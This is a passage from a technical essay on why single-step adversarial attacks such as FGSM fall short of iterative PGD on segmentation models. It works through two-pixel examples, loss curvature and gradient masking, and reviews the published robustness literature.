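| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | −2 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | −3 | 1 | −0.12 |
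| 5 | (0.75, 1) | −2.75 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | (0.5, 1) | −2.5 | −1 | −2.00 |

After four steps, PGD has reached the point where FGSM stopped, but it now computes a new gradient with different weights. Pixel 1's weight can hardly grow, since $q_1$ is already 0.95 and can't exceed 1. The rise in $d_2$ has reduced pixel 2's margin, and $q_2$ has grown from 0.018 to 0.27. The sign for $d_1$ therefore changes, PGD reverses the direction of its steps in $d_1$, and after six steps both pixels are wrong.

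In case B, $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, so pixel 2 reacts half as strongly to $d_1$ and a little over half as strongly to $d_2$. FGSM again ends at $(1, 1)$, with margins of −3 and 2. PGD also reaches that corner, but this time it stays there however many more steps it takes. Pixel 1 has been misclassified since the second step, yet it still dominates the gradient, with $q_1 = 0.95$ against $2q_2 = 0.24$.

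PGD stops at $(1, 1)$ even though the summed loss is higher at $(-1, 1)$, where both pixels are wrong (3.44 compared with 3.18). It can't get from the first corner to the second because the loss falls at first on the way. A random start would sometimes help, since PGD reaches $(-1, 1)$ if it starts from $(-1, 0)$.

The attacker can also drop each pixel from the loss once the model predicts it incorrectly, which is called masking. The next table compares plain and masked PGD in case B.

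| Steps taken | Plain: $(d_1, d_2)$ | Plain: $m_1$, $m_2$ | Masked: $(d_1, d_2)$ | Masked: $m_1$, $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 4 | (0, 0) | 1, 4 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0, 3.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0, 3.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1, 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1, 3 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | −2, 2.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | −1.5, 1.5 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | −3, 2 | (0, 1) | −2, 0 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | −3, 2 | (−0.25, 1) | −1.75, −0.5 |

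Pixel 1 becomes wrong at the second step. From then on, the masked attack follows only pixel 2's gradient, which lowers $d_1$, and both pixels are wrong by the fifth step. Pixel 1 stays wrong because the rise in $d_2$ outweighs the fall in $d_1$. This is luck, because the masked loss does not prevent a dropped pixel from becoming right again.

In this example, a single masked step is the same as FGSM, because the model classifies both pixels correctly on the clean image and the mask drops neither. Masking becomes useful only in an iterative attack, after an earlier step has made the model misclassify some pixels.

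All the scores here are linear, so one step would be the best possible attack against either pixel alone, moving to $(1, 1)$ for pixel 1 and to $(-1, 1)$ for pixel 2. The failure therefore comes from having several outputs, and it can occur even when the network responds linearly to the image. The summed loss is curved only because each pixel's weight in the gradient changes as the margins change. With one pixel, a change of weight affects only the gradient's length, but with two it also affects the direction, and so which pixel the gradient is useful for attacking.

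The single step would have worked with better weights. If the attacker minimised $m_1 + m_2$, which weights both margins equally, one step would move to $(-1, 1)$ in both cases and flip both pixels. But equal weights don't always work. Dividing both of pixel 2's scores by ten in case B doesn't change its label on any image, but the equally weighted step then moves to $(1, 1)$ and doesn't flip pixel 2. Good weights depend on how far each margin has to fall and how far it can fall within the budget while the other pixels are flipped too, and one gradient on the clean image doesn't contain that information.

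In some cases, no choice of weights is enough, because FGSM normally ends at a corner of the box. Suppose the margins are $m_1 = 1 + 2d_1 - 2d_2$ and $m_2 = 1.2 - 2d_1 - 2d_2$. At each of the four corners, at least one pixel is classified correctly. At $(0, 1)$, both are wrong, with margins of −1 and −0.8. Masked PGD with a step of 0.25 reaches this point in four steps, while plain PGD ends at the same corner as FGSM, $(-1, 1)$. Making several pixels wrong at once can require leaving an input value near its original level, which small steps can do.

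### How much do the pixels that start out wrong explain?

Unlike in the example, real models already misclassify some pixels in clean images. These pixels have large weights in the first gradient, so masking them should help even a single-step attack. SegFGSM, the single-step attack by Gu's group, ignores these pixels and therefore gives an estimate of how much they matter.

Gu and colleagues multiply the loss of the correct pixels by $1-\lambda$ and that of the wrong pixels by $\lambda$. Their schedule, $\lambda(t) = (t-1)/2T$ for step $t$ of $T$, gives $\lambda = 0$ when there is only one step, so only the correct pixels count. One sentence in their paper gives $\lambda = 1$ for SegFGSM, which would count only the wrong pixels, but this must be a slip, since they describe the attack elsewhere as using only the correct ones.

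They argue that a single-step attack can safely ignore pixels the model already misclassifies in the clean image, because small perturbations rarely correct these mistakes. The table shows the mIoU under each attack and how much of the gap between FGSM and PGD10 is closed by masking them.

| Model | FGSM | SegFGSM | PGD10 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 36.76 | 30.80 | 5.21 | 19% |
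| DeepLabv3, VOC | 37.59 | 31.58 | 4.36 | 18% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 43.76 | 38.53 | 0.96 | 12% |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 42.79 | 37.97 | 1.07 | 12% |
| PGD3-trained PSPNet, VOC | 55.33 | 53.98 | 20.04 | 4% |
| PGD3-trained PSPNet, Cityscapes | 57.5 | 56.53 | 28.79 | 3% |

The mask closes less than a fifth of the gap on every model in the table and almost none of it on the adversarially trained ones.

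Judging by the scores, pixels that are wrong at the start seem to explain little of FGSM's weakness, though Gu's group doesn't draw this conclusion. The loss weights may still contribute, because SegFGSM can't react to pixels that become wrong during the step and doesn't correct the imbalance between barely right and confident pixels. In the two-pixel example, that imbalance alone made the single step fail.

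### Do more outputs make a model more robust?

If outputs compete for one perturbation, a model with more outputs should be harder to attack. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They studied models that perform several tasks on the same image, such as segmentation and depth estimation, and treated a segmentation model as a special case in which each pixel is a task.

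They define vulnerability as the largest change in the average loss that any perturbation of a given size can cause, averaged over images. For a very small perturbation, the loss is nearly linear, and this change is proportional to the size of the gradient. The theorem measures both perturbations and gradients by their L2 length, the root of the sum of squares over all input values. Let $r_i$ be the gradient of task $i$'s loss with respect to the image, and $M$ the number of tasks under attack. The attacker follows the average gradient $R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i$. Squaring it gives

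$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big( \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} \mathbb{E}[r_i \cdot r_j] \Big).$$

Mao and colleagues assume that the gradients have a mean of zero, so the products become covariances, and that all have the same variance. Taking the root then gives their theorem, which says that vulnerability is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_i)}}{M}}.$$

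If the gradients of $M$ outputs are uncorrelated, they partly cancel when averaged, and vulnerability falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$. For the 524,288 labels of a half-resolution Cityscapes image, vulnerability would fall by a factor of 724. Mao's group says that with infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, no perturbation could fool them all.

Correlation between gradients limits how far adding tasks can reduce vulnerability. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation $\rho$, the formula simplifies to $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}$, which can't fall below $\sqrt{\rho}$ however many tasks there are. A correlation of 0.1 keeps vulnerability at or above about 32% of its single-task value, and 0.01 keeps it at or above 10%. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so their gradients are probably correlated.

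The pixel experiment by Mao's group fits this pattern. They attacked random subsets of the output pixels of a pretrained segmentation model, a dilated residual network, on Cityscapes and averaged the results over 20 subsets of each size. As the subsets grew, the gradient of the average loss became smaller, and the network classified more of the chosen pixels correctly under both FGSM and PGD. The improvement was fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to lie far apart, and slowed as the subsets took in more neighbouring pixels.

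In their other experiments, they added whole tasks one by one. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, the gradient generally shrank with each added task. The exception was depth estimation, which they attribute to its wide range of output values and the large losses that result. When they attacked all tasks at once on Cityscapes, training on extra tasks helped segmentation only slightly. The mIoU under PGD was 15.75 for a model trained on segmentation alone and 16.36 for one that also learned depth and image reconstruction.

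In another test, they attacked segmentation alone, with a budget of 4/255. The single-task model's mIoU was 26.35 under FGSM, 13.04 under PGD10 and 10.15 under PGD100. A multitask model scored 26.79, 14.76 and 11.22 under the same attacks. Training on extra tasks raised mIoU under PGD100 by about one point, while increasing the attack from one step to a hundred lowered it by about 16 points for both models.

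Some of the theorem's assumptions are doubtful. Mao and colleagues justify the zero-mean assumption by saying that training has converged. But convergence makes the average gradient vanish with respect to the network's weights, not necessarily with respect to the image. They also call the gradients "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), although the theorem is about correlated gradients. The proof doesn't require independence, but it does require equal variances. These are implausible for pixels because the cross-entropy weights can make one pixel count 99 times as much as another.

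In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such an inequality between tasks in a model that predicts segmentation, depth and surface orientation for indoor images. Attacking the sum of the three losses had much the same effect as attacking segmentation alone, which suggests that segmentation dominated the gradient. Taking the sign of each task's gradient before adding them removed this dominance, but the attack was still weak because it discarded the gradients' sizes.

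Their own attack divides each task's gradient by the current value of that task's loss. The comparison with pixels is loose, since tasks use loss functions with different scales, while all pixels share the same one. Still, the same weighting in case B would give pixels 1 and 2 almost equal weights on the clean image, and a single step would flip both.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of the theory in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. They trained 935 models on combinations of 11 Taskonomy tasks and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD. Extra tasks made models more robust when the attack limited the perturbation's L2 length, as Mao's group had claimed, but didn't reliably help when it limited the change to each input value, as in the ε budget used for segmentation. They also didn't reliably help at budgets above 4/255. With two larger networks, ResNet-50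 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

The two norms may differ here mainly because they allow perturbations of very different sizes. Ghamizi and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for both. Under L2 this limits the length of the whole perturbation, while a limit of 8/255 on each value allows a perturbation up to 443 times as long in a 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour channels. The theorem assumes tiny perturbations, so it should hold better under the L2 limit. The choice of norm alone is a less likely cause, because gradients cancel separately at every input value under either norm.

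Ghamizi's group concludes that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each added task is. They also found that giving vulnerable tasks less weight in the loss made models look much more robust to PGD. This reweighting changed the direction of the attacker's gradient without removing the weakness, and the improvement disappeared under Auto-PGD, which adapts PGD's step size, and under an attack that adjusted the task weights at every step.

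Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed the result of Mao's group for L2 attacks and say that they "tone down" the claim, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this work overturned the conclusion. Ghamizi's group also varied the number of tasks, not the number of pixels within one task, so their results do not refute the pixel experiment. They avoided Cityscapes, the dataset used in that experiment, because earlier work had found that models trained on it were weak even against single-task attacks.

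Mao and colleagues offer their theorem as a formal explanation of why segmentation models are inherently robust. It can help explain why the first step of an attack achieves little, but not why single-step and iterative attacks differ. Their definition of vulnerability covers every perturbation, including those that an iterative attack finds, but the theorem replaces the loss with its linear approximation. If that approximation were exact, one step would already be the best attack and more steps would gain nothing.

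Case A shows how far the linear estimate can be off. On the clean image, the gradients of the two pixels have a cosine similarity of 0.67. For two gradients of equal size, the theorem would predict a vulnerability only 9% lower than for a single pixel, which is too small a reduction to suggest that one step will fail. The linear estimate of the largest possible increase in the summed loss is 1.13, but FGSM increases it by 3.03, and the best perturbation within the budget increases it by 7.98.

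## How does the curvature of the loss limit a single step?

The linear estimate was far too low in case A of the two-pixel example because the loss is curved, meaning that its gradient changes as the image changes. How much this weakens a single-step attack depends on the length of the step and on whether the curvature changes the gradient's direction or only its magnitude.

### When one step is enough on a curved loss

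Close to the clean image, a quadratic function approximates the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i \delta_j.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which gradient entry $i$ changes as input value $j$ rises. FGSM sets $\delta_i = \epsilon s_i$, where $s_i$ is the sign of $g_i$, so its gain is

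$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \;+\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} H_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The first term is the gain on a linear loss, and the second corrects for curvature. Doubling the budget doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

If the correction is negative, a full step may carry the image past a peak in the loss. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training robust classifiers, derives the best step length along the FGSM direction for a quadratic loss, which is $\sum_i |g_i|$ divided by $-\sum_{i}\sum_{j} H_{ij} s_i s_j$. The method estimates this length from two gradients, one before and one after a trial step, to avoid computing the Hessian, which has 22.7 billion entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

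A shorter step doesn't help if the direction itself is wrong. On a quadratic loss, gradient entry $i$ at the perturbed image is $g_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$. No $\delta_j$ can exceed ε in size, so the entry changes by at most $\epsilon\sum_j |H_{ij}|$. It therefore keeps its sign throughout the box if

$$|g_i| > \epsilon \sum_j |H_{ij}|.$$

If this holds for every input value, moving any value in its FGSM direction raises the loss from every point in the box. The FGSM corner therefore has the highest loss in the box, and PGD reaches it from any starting point.

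A made-up loss with two input values and one output shows how the condition fails as the budget grows. The loss increases by $3\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 2\delta_1\delta_2$, so its gradient is $(3 - 2\delta_2,\; 1 - 2\delta_1)$. The absolute Hessian entries in each row add up to 2, so the condition is $3 > 2\epsilon$ for the first input value and $1 > 2\epsilon$ for the second.

| Budget ε | Linear gain | Curvature term | FGSM's actual gain | Largest possible gain |
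|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 12 |

At a budget of 0.25, both inequalities hold and FGSM is optimal. At 0.5, the second becomes an equality and two corners tie for the highest loss. At 1, FGSM moves to $(1, 1)$ and achieves only half of the possible increase in loss, because raising $\delta_2$ lowers the loss once $\delta_1$ exceeds 0.5. PGD with a step of 0.25 first raises $\delta_2$, then lowers it, and reaches the best corner, $(1, -1)$, after nine steps. At a budget of 2, FGSM does not increase the loss at all.

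The condition guarantees that one step is enough, but one step can also be enough without it. For example, in the logistic regression with 150,528 inputs and an average weight of 0.001, the condition fails at a perturbation size of 8/255 for every image whose correct class has a probability above 0.21. FGSM is still optimal for all of these images because the curvature changes only the gradient's length, not its direction.

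Teymourian and colleagues have a formula that captures this difference. For a short step of size $\alpha$ along a direction $v$, the cosine between the gradients before and after the step falls below 1 by about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|},$$

where $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ at right angles to the gradient. The part along the gradient drops out.

An attacker can check whether the gradient turns enough to hurt FGSM by computing one more gradient, at the corner FGSM reaches. On a quadratic loss, each gradient entry changes at a constant rate between the clean image and that corner, so an entry with the same sign at both ends keeps that sign in between. If all the signs match, PGD from the clean image follows the same straight path to the same corner.

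### Curvature from the softmax and from the network

The curvature of a segmentation loss has two sources. Softmax cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, and the scores are curved functions of the image. For $N$ pixels with two classes each, let $m_i$ be the margin of pixel $i$ and $q_i$ the probability of its wrong class. The Hessian of the average loss is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( q_i(1-q_i)\, \nabla m_i \nabla m_i^{\top} \;-\; q_i \nabla^2 m_i \Big).$$

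The term with $q_i(1-q_i)$ comes from the softmax loss and is present even if every score is linear. The term with $\nabla^2 m_i$, the Hessian of the margin, comes from the network. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) shows in its appendix that with more classes, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ replaces $q_i(1-q_i)$.

The softmax term is largest for pixels where the two classes are equally likely. Its factor $q_i(1-q_i)$ is 0.25 there and about 0.01 when the correct class has a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. The term is never negative, so with linear scores, the loss always rises by at least the linear estimate. This is why FGSM raised the loss by more than that estimate in the two-pixel example.

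Softmax curvature does not weaken a one-step attack on a single two-class output. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) shows that, if the network's own curvature is ignored, the loss's Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and the rest are zero. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along perpendicular directions, so the loss curves only in the direction of the gradient.

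With many pixels, each softmax term curves the loss along that pixel's own direction, and together the terms can change the gradient's direction. In the two-pixel example, a second gradient was useful because the pixel weights shifted, and that shift is the effect of this same curvature on each pixel. Softmax curvature is therefore not a separate explanation from competition between pixels, though the network's curvature is.

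Summing the loss over pixels can also make the first gradient zero where the loss is curved. If two pixels have margins of $1 - 3d$ and $1 + 3d$, their gradients cancel at $d = 0$ and FGSM has no direction to follow. The curvature terms from the softmax still add up, and moving to $d = 1$ or $d = -1$ makes one pixel wrong and raises the summed loss from 0.63 to 2.15.

The network's curvature behaves differently. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The scores are then linear until a unit switches on or off, at which point the gradient jumps. Take a pixel with the margin

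$$m(d) = 0.3 - d + 3\max(0,\, d - 0.5).$$

A step to $d = 0.5$ gives a margin of −0.2 and misclassifies the pixel. A full step to $d = 1$ switches the unit on and gives a margin of 0.8, which is larger than the margin on the clean image. The Hessian of this margin is zero at $d = 0$, so it can't be used to predict the switch.

The network terms can have either sign, so they may partly cancel when summed over thousands of pixels. A unit that switches in an early layer can change many margins at once because it affects many pixels, while one in a late layer usually affects fewer pixels and changes the average less. The factor $q_i$ again gives more weight to pixels that are already badly wrong, so a unit that affects only those pixels can reverse the sign of an input value's gradient.

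Softmax curvature can't reduce FGSM's gain below the linear prediction, so any shortfall must come from the network. A tester can check for a shortfall by comparing the actual increase in the loss with $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ for the clipped perturbation.

### Measurements on classifiers

The clearest evidence that curvature widens the gap between single-step and iterative attacks comes from image classifiers. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, then fine-tuned it on attacked images for 20 epochs. They computed the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues for 100 test images before and after the fine-tuning.

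A standard Hessian does not capture ReLUs switching on or off, so curvature was measured by comparing gradients a finite distance apart. The original network had only a few large eigenvalues, and fine-tuning greatly reduced them. The table shows the accuracy of the original and fine-tuned networks under attack at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD7 | PGD20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
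| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and PGD20 shrinks from 37.8 points on the original network to 4.1 on the fine-tuned one, only partly because the fine-tuned network is harder to fool. FGSM produces 62% as many errors as PGD20 on the original network and 90% as many on the fine-tuned one, counting images the network got wrong without any attack.

Fine-tuning also brought the most curved direction closer to the gradient. The average cosine between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.90 over 1,000 test images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this alignment to argue that their bounds on robustness are nearly tight. It should also make the remaining curvature less harmful to FGSM, because curvature along the gradient doesn't change the gradient's direction.

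Their main claim is that low curvature makes a network robust. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 and must rise by 1 to cause an error. Without curvature, the attacker must move a distance of 1, but with a curvature of 4 along the slope, a distance of 0.5 is enough. Such curvature helps FGSM as much as PGD, so the link between curvature and robustness doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two attacks.

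To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group fine-tuned networks with a penalty called CURE instead of training them on attacked images. CURE penalises the difference between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient a short distance away in the FGSM direction. Under PGD20 at 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. A larger network trained with CURE had 41.4% accuracy under PGD20 and 41.1% under PGD100, so 80 extra steps lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The group doesn't report FGSM results for these networks.

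Qin and colleagues measured the failure of the linear prediction directly. Their local linearity measure, $\gamma$, is the largest error of that prediction anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma = \max_{\delta} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta \big|.$$

$\gamma$ also limits how far FGSM can fall short of the best perturbation. The best perturbation raises the loss by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| + \gamma$, and FGSM raises it by at least $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| - \gamma$, so the shortfall is at most $2\gamma$. On CIFAR-10 classifiers that Qin's group trained with at least four PGD steps, $\gamma$ was on the order of 0.1, which limits the shortfall to a few tenths of a unit of loss. On those trained with only one or two steps, $\gamma$ was on the order of 10, too large for the limit to be useful. The group estimated the maximum with 50 PGD steps, so the true values may be higher.

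They then trained networks with a penalty on $\gamma$, a method called local linearity regularisation (LLR), and compared it with other defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The table gives the accuracy of one architecture under three attacks, the last of which targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | 20 sign steps | 200 steps, 20 restarts | 200 steps per wrong class |
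|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

From the first attack to the second, accuracy falls by 2.8 points for the adversarially trained network and by 1.2 or 1.3 points for the others. This difference fits the curvature explanation, but even the weakest attack here takes 20 steps, and the second also uses a different optimiser. Qin and colleagues emphasise a larger contrast, a drop of 5.64 points for adversarial training against 2.18 for LLR. That comparison changes the attack's target as well as its strength, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the number of steps alone.

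In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) compared single-step FGSM with iterative PGD while training a ResNet-18 on FGSM images at 8/255. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the perturbation box, which is 1 for a linear loss. At first, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The two losses diverged only when the single-step training itself made the loss highly curved, and gradient alignment dropped sharply at that point.

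*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) follows a path of intermediate networks between two trained classifiers. Along the path, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which measures the loss's curvature, rises and falls with the loss on images perturbed by a ten-step attack. This is a correlation and includes no comparison with a single-step attack.

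In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) studied larger models, Swin transformers on ImageNet. They divided the Hessian's largest curvature by the length of the gradient to get the gradient's relative rate of change. The average over 3,200 images was about 10,000 for a standard model and 2.17 for an adversarially trained one, although the values varied enormously between images.

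Even a curvature of 2.17 is too high to guarantee that the gradient's signs stay the same over the step. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an FGSM step at 4/255 has a length of about 6 for these images. If the loss were quadratic, a step of that length in the most curved direction would change the gradient by about 13 times its original length. If FGSM works well on such a model, either most of this curvature must not turn the gradient, or the curvature must weaken with distance from the clean image.

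Models with similar curvature at the clean image can also differ in curvature further away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a third model with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Its relative curvature at clean images was 2.15, nearly the same as the adversarially trained model's, but rose much faster along the path of a PGD attack. Its accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for the adversarially trained model.

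Curvature also depends on the dataset. SORA adjusts its training step to the measured curvature, up to twice the budget. On CIFAR-10, it used the maximum step almost throughout training, which suggests a nearly linear loss. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the step kept changing. The resulting PathMNIST classifier scored 57.51% under FGSM and 45.56% under PGD10, a gap of about 12 points despite training designed to deal with curvature.

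### Does this carry over to segmentation models?

No published study appears to have measured input curvature or gradient alignment for segmentation, detection or optical-flow models. The curvature explanation for these models is therefore an inference from classifiers and from how attacks behave. It may be wrong, since Arnab and colleagues found that some accepted observations about iterative attacks on classifiers didn't hold for segmentation.

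*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) and *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) report that the losses for an object's class and its location have gradients that point in inconsistent directions. These are gradients of different losses at the same image, so their disagreement reflects competition between the losses rather than curvature. Measuring curvature would require comparing gradients of the same loss at different images.

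The results for adversarially trained segmentation models don't easily fit those for classifiers. On the fine-tuned classifier, FGSM did nearly as much damage as PGD20, but on the PSPNet that Gu and colleagues trained with three-step PGD on Cityscapes, FGSM lowered mIoU by only 20% as much as PGD100 did. If adversarial training had flattened the loss of both models, the difference would suggest competition between pixels.

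But three steps may not have been enough to flatten the loss. In experiments by Qin's group, the loss became nearly linear between two and four training steps. Extra attack steps lowered mIoU far less for the PSPNet that Gu's group trained with seven steps than for the one trained with three. That would fit a flatter loss, though nobody measured how flat it was. The segmentation attacks also used twice the budget of the classifier test, which would quadruple the curvature term on the same quadratic loss.

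The curvature of the summed loss combines the softmax and network terms, so measuring it alone wouldn't show how much each one limits a single step. Reducing the perturbation budget wouldn't separate their effects either. With a very small perturbation, the network is nearly linear and the pixel weights hardly change, so both reasons for recomputing the gradient weaken.

A better experiment would replace the network with its linear approximation at the clean image, keep the softmax loss, and run PGD on that. The approximation has the same gradient at the clean image as the real network, so FGSM produces the same perturbation for both. Any further gain by PGD on the approximation would come from changing pixel weights, since the approximation has no curvature of its own. If PGD beats FGSM there by as many pixels as on the real network, competition is enough to explain the gap. If the two attacks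 do about equally well there, the network's curvature is the more likely cause. The experiment is practical because standard software can multiply by the matrix of score gradients without storing it.

Attacking one pixel's prediction at a time would test whether the network itself causes FGSM to fail. With a single pixel and a fixed wrong class, the attacker can lower the margin directly, which removes both competition and softmax curvature. If FGSM still fails where PGD succeeds, the network must be curved, or its gradient must be misleading for some other reason. Mao and colleagues attacked small random subsets of pixels with both methods, but they studied how robustness changes with the number of pixels, not how the gap between the attacks changes.

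Existing attacks on segmentation give only indirect evidence about whether the gradient changes between steps because of the softmax or because of the network. CosPGD, by Agnihotri and colleagues, multiplies each pixel's loss by the similarity between its current prediction and the correct label, which gives more weight to pixels that are still right. It does more damage than PGD on the same network, so the pixel weights matter. But CosPGD also recomputes the gradient at every step, which would help whether the softmax or the network had changed it.

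## When does the gradient itself mislead the attacker?

Competition between pixels and curvature both limit what one gradient can do, but an attacker can often work around them by computing a new gradient after each small step. This sometimes fails because of gradient masking, where the model makes errors within the budget but the gradient of the usual loss doesn't lead to them. The model then looks robust even though another attack can find those errors.

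Standard segmentation models show little sign of gradient masking. PGD removes 87% to 99% of their mIoU, which would be unlikely if their gradients were useless, and attacks computed on the model itself do far more damage than attacks transferred from other models. The clearest case of masking in segmentation involves a layer that smooths labels across neighbouring pixels. Outside segmentation, the best-studied cases are classifiers trained on single-step attacks.

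### Broken gradients and their warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the same machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Some defences shatter the gradient, making it wrong or non-existent. Rounding each pixel value to a few levels does this, because the rounded value is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the rounding as usual but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

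Randomised defences resize or otherwise alter the image at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this. Other defences pass the image through a long loop of computation, and the gradient vanishes or explodes because it is a product of many factors. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating the loop by expressing the image in different variables.

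Arnab and colleagues addressed shattered and random gradients together in an attack on the multiscale Deeplab v2. They recompressed each VOC image as a JPEG of random quality before passing it to the network. The targeted iterative attack, computed without the recompression, left an mIoU of 47.7 at a budget of 8. When they averaged the gradient over ten random draws and computed it as if compression left the image unchanged, the mIoU fell to 19.7. The ordinary attack on the network without recompression left 15.5, so the adapted attack removed most of the apparent protection.

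No sharp line separates gradient masking from an optimisation problem that is merely hard, since strong curvature can also make a gradient misleading. One useful test is to check whether an attacker with less information does better. An attack computed on another model should do worse than one computed on the target if the problem is merely hard, but it may do better if the gradient is masked.

Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs, each of which suggests that an attack isn't working properly:

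- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients beats one that does.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.

Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of gradient masking may not fit every case, and the signs can also appear without masking if the iterative attack is poor. On logistic regression, three PGD steps from a random start can do less damage than FGSM, even though the gradient there is a perfect guide. Athalye and colleagues ran their own attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps. The reversal on Cityscapes at a budget of 32 also matches the first sign, a single-step attack beating an iterative one, but small steps and heavy noise are more likely causes than masking.

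### A smoothing layer that resists the wrong attacks

A conditional random field (CRF) adjusts a segmentation map so that nearby or similarly coloured pixels tend to get the same label. CRF-RNN adds a CRF to the FCN8s network as its final layer. This layer computes its labels in repeated rounds, a procedure called mean-field inference, and is trained together with the rest of the network.

Arnab and colleagues expected the CRF layer to filter out adversarial perturbations, which usually look like fine-grained noise. On VOC, CRF-RNN kept markedly more of its IoU than FCN8s under both FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack. They show this only as curves and leave CRF-RNN out of their mIoU tables.

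Smoothing was not the main reason for the robustness to FGSM. Widening the layer's filters, which makes the labels smoother, did not improve it, and narrower filters often did better. However, giving more weight to the term that compares pixels by position alone also favours smoother labels, and this tended to increase robustness. The paper's conclusion that smoothing has no effect is therefore a little too strong.

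Robustness was more closely related to the network's confidence. CRF-RNN gave its predicted label an average probability of 99.1%, compared with 95.2% for FCN8s. Average entropy, which measures how widely a pixel's probability is spread over the classes, was 0.025 nats for CRF-RNN and 0.13 nats for FCN8s.

Two further experiments showed that most of CRF-RNN's apparent resistance was not real. FGSM perturbations computed on FCN8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than those computed on CRF-RNN itself, which is the second warning sign. When Arnab and colleagues used targeted attacks, either single-step or iterative, the two networks were about equally robust.

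The same pattern appeared on Deeplab v2 with a CRF added after training. This comparison is cleaner because the underlying network is the same with and without the CRF. An FGSM attacker did better by ignoring the CRF than by computing the gradient through it.

A sentence at the end of the paper's discussion states that CRFs give no robustness to untargeted attacks. This contradicts the paper's own curves and an earlier subsection heading. "Untargeted" is probably a mistake for "targeted".

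### How can confidence weaken an attack that uses only signs?

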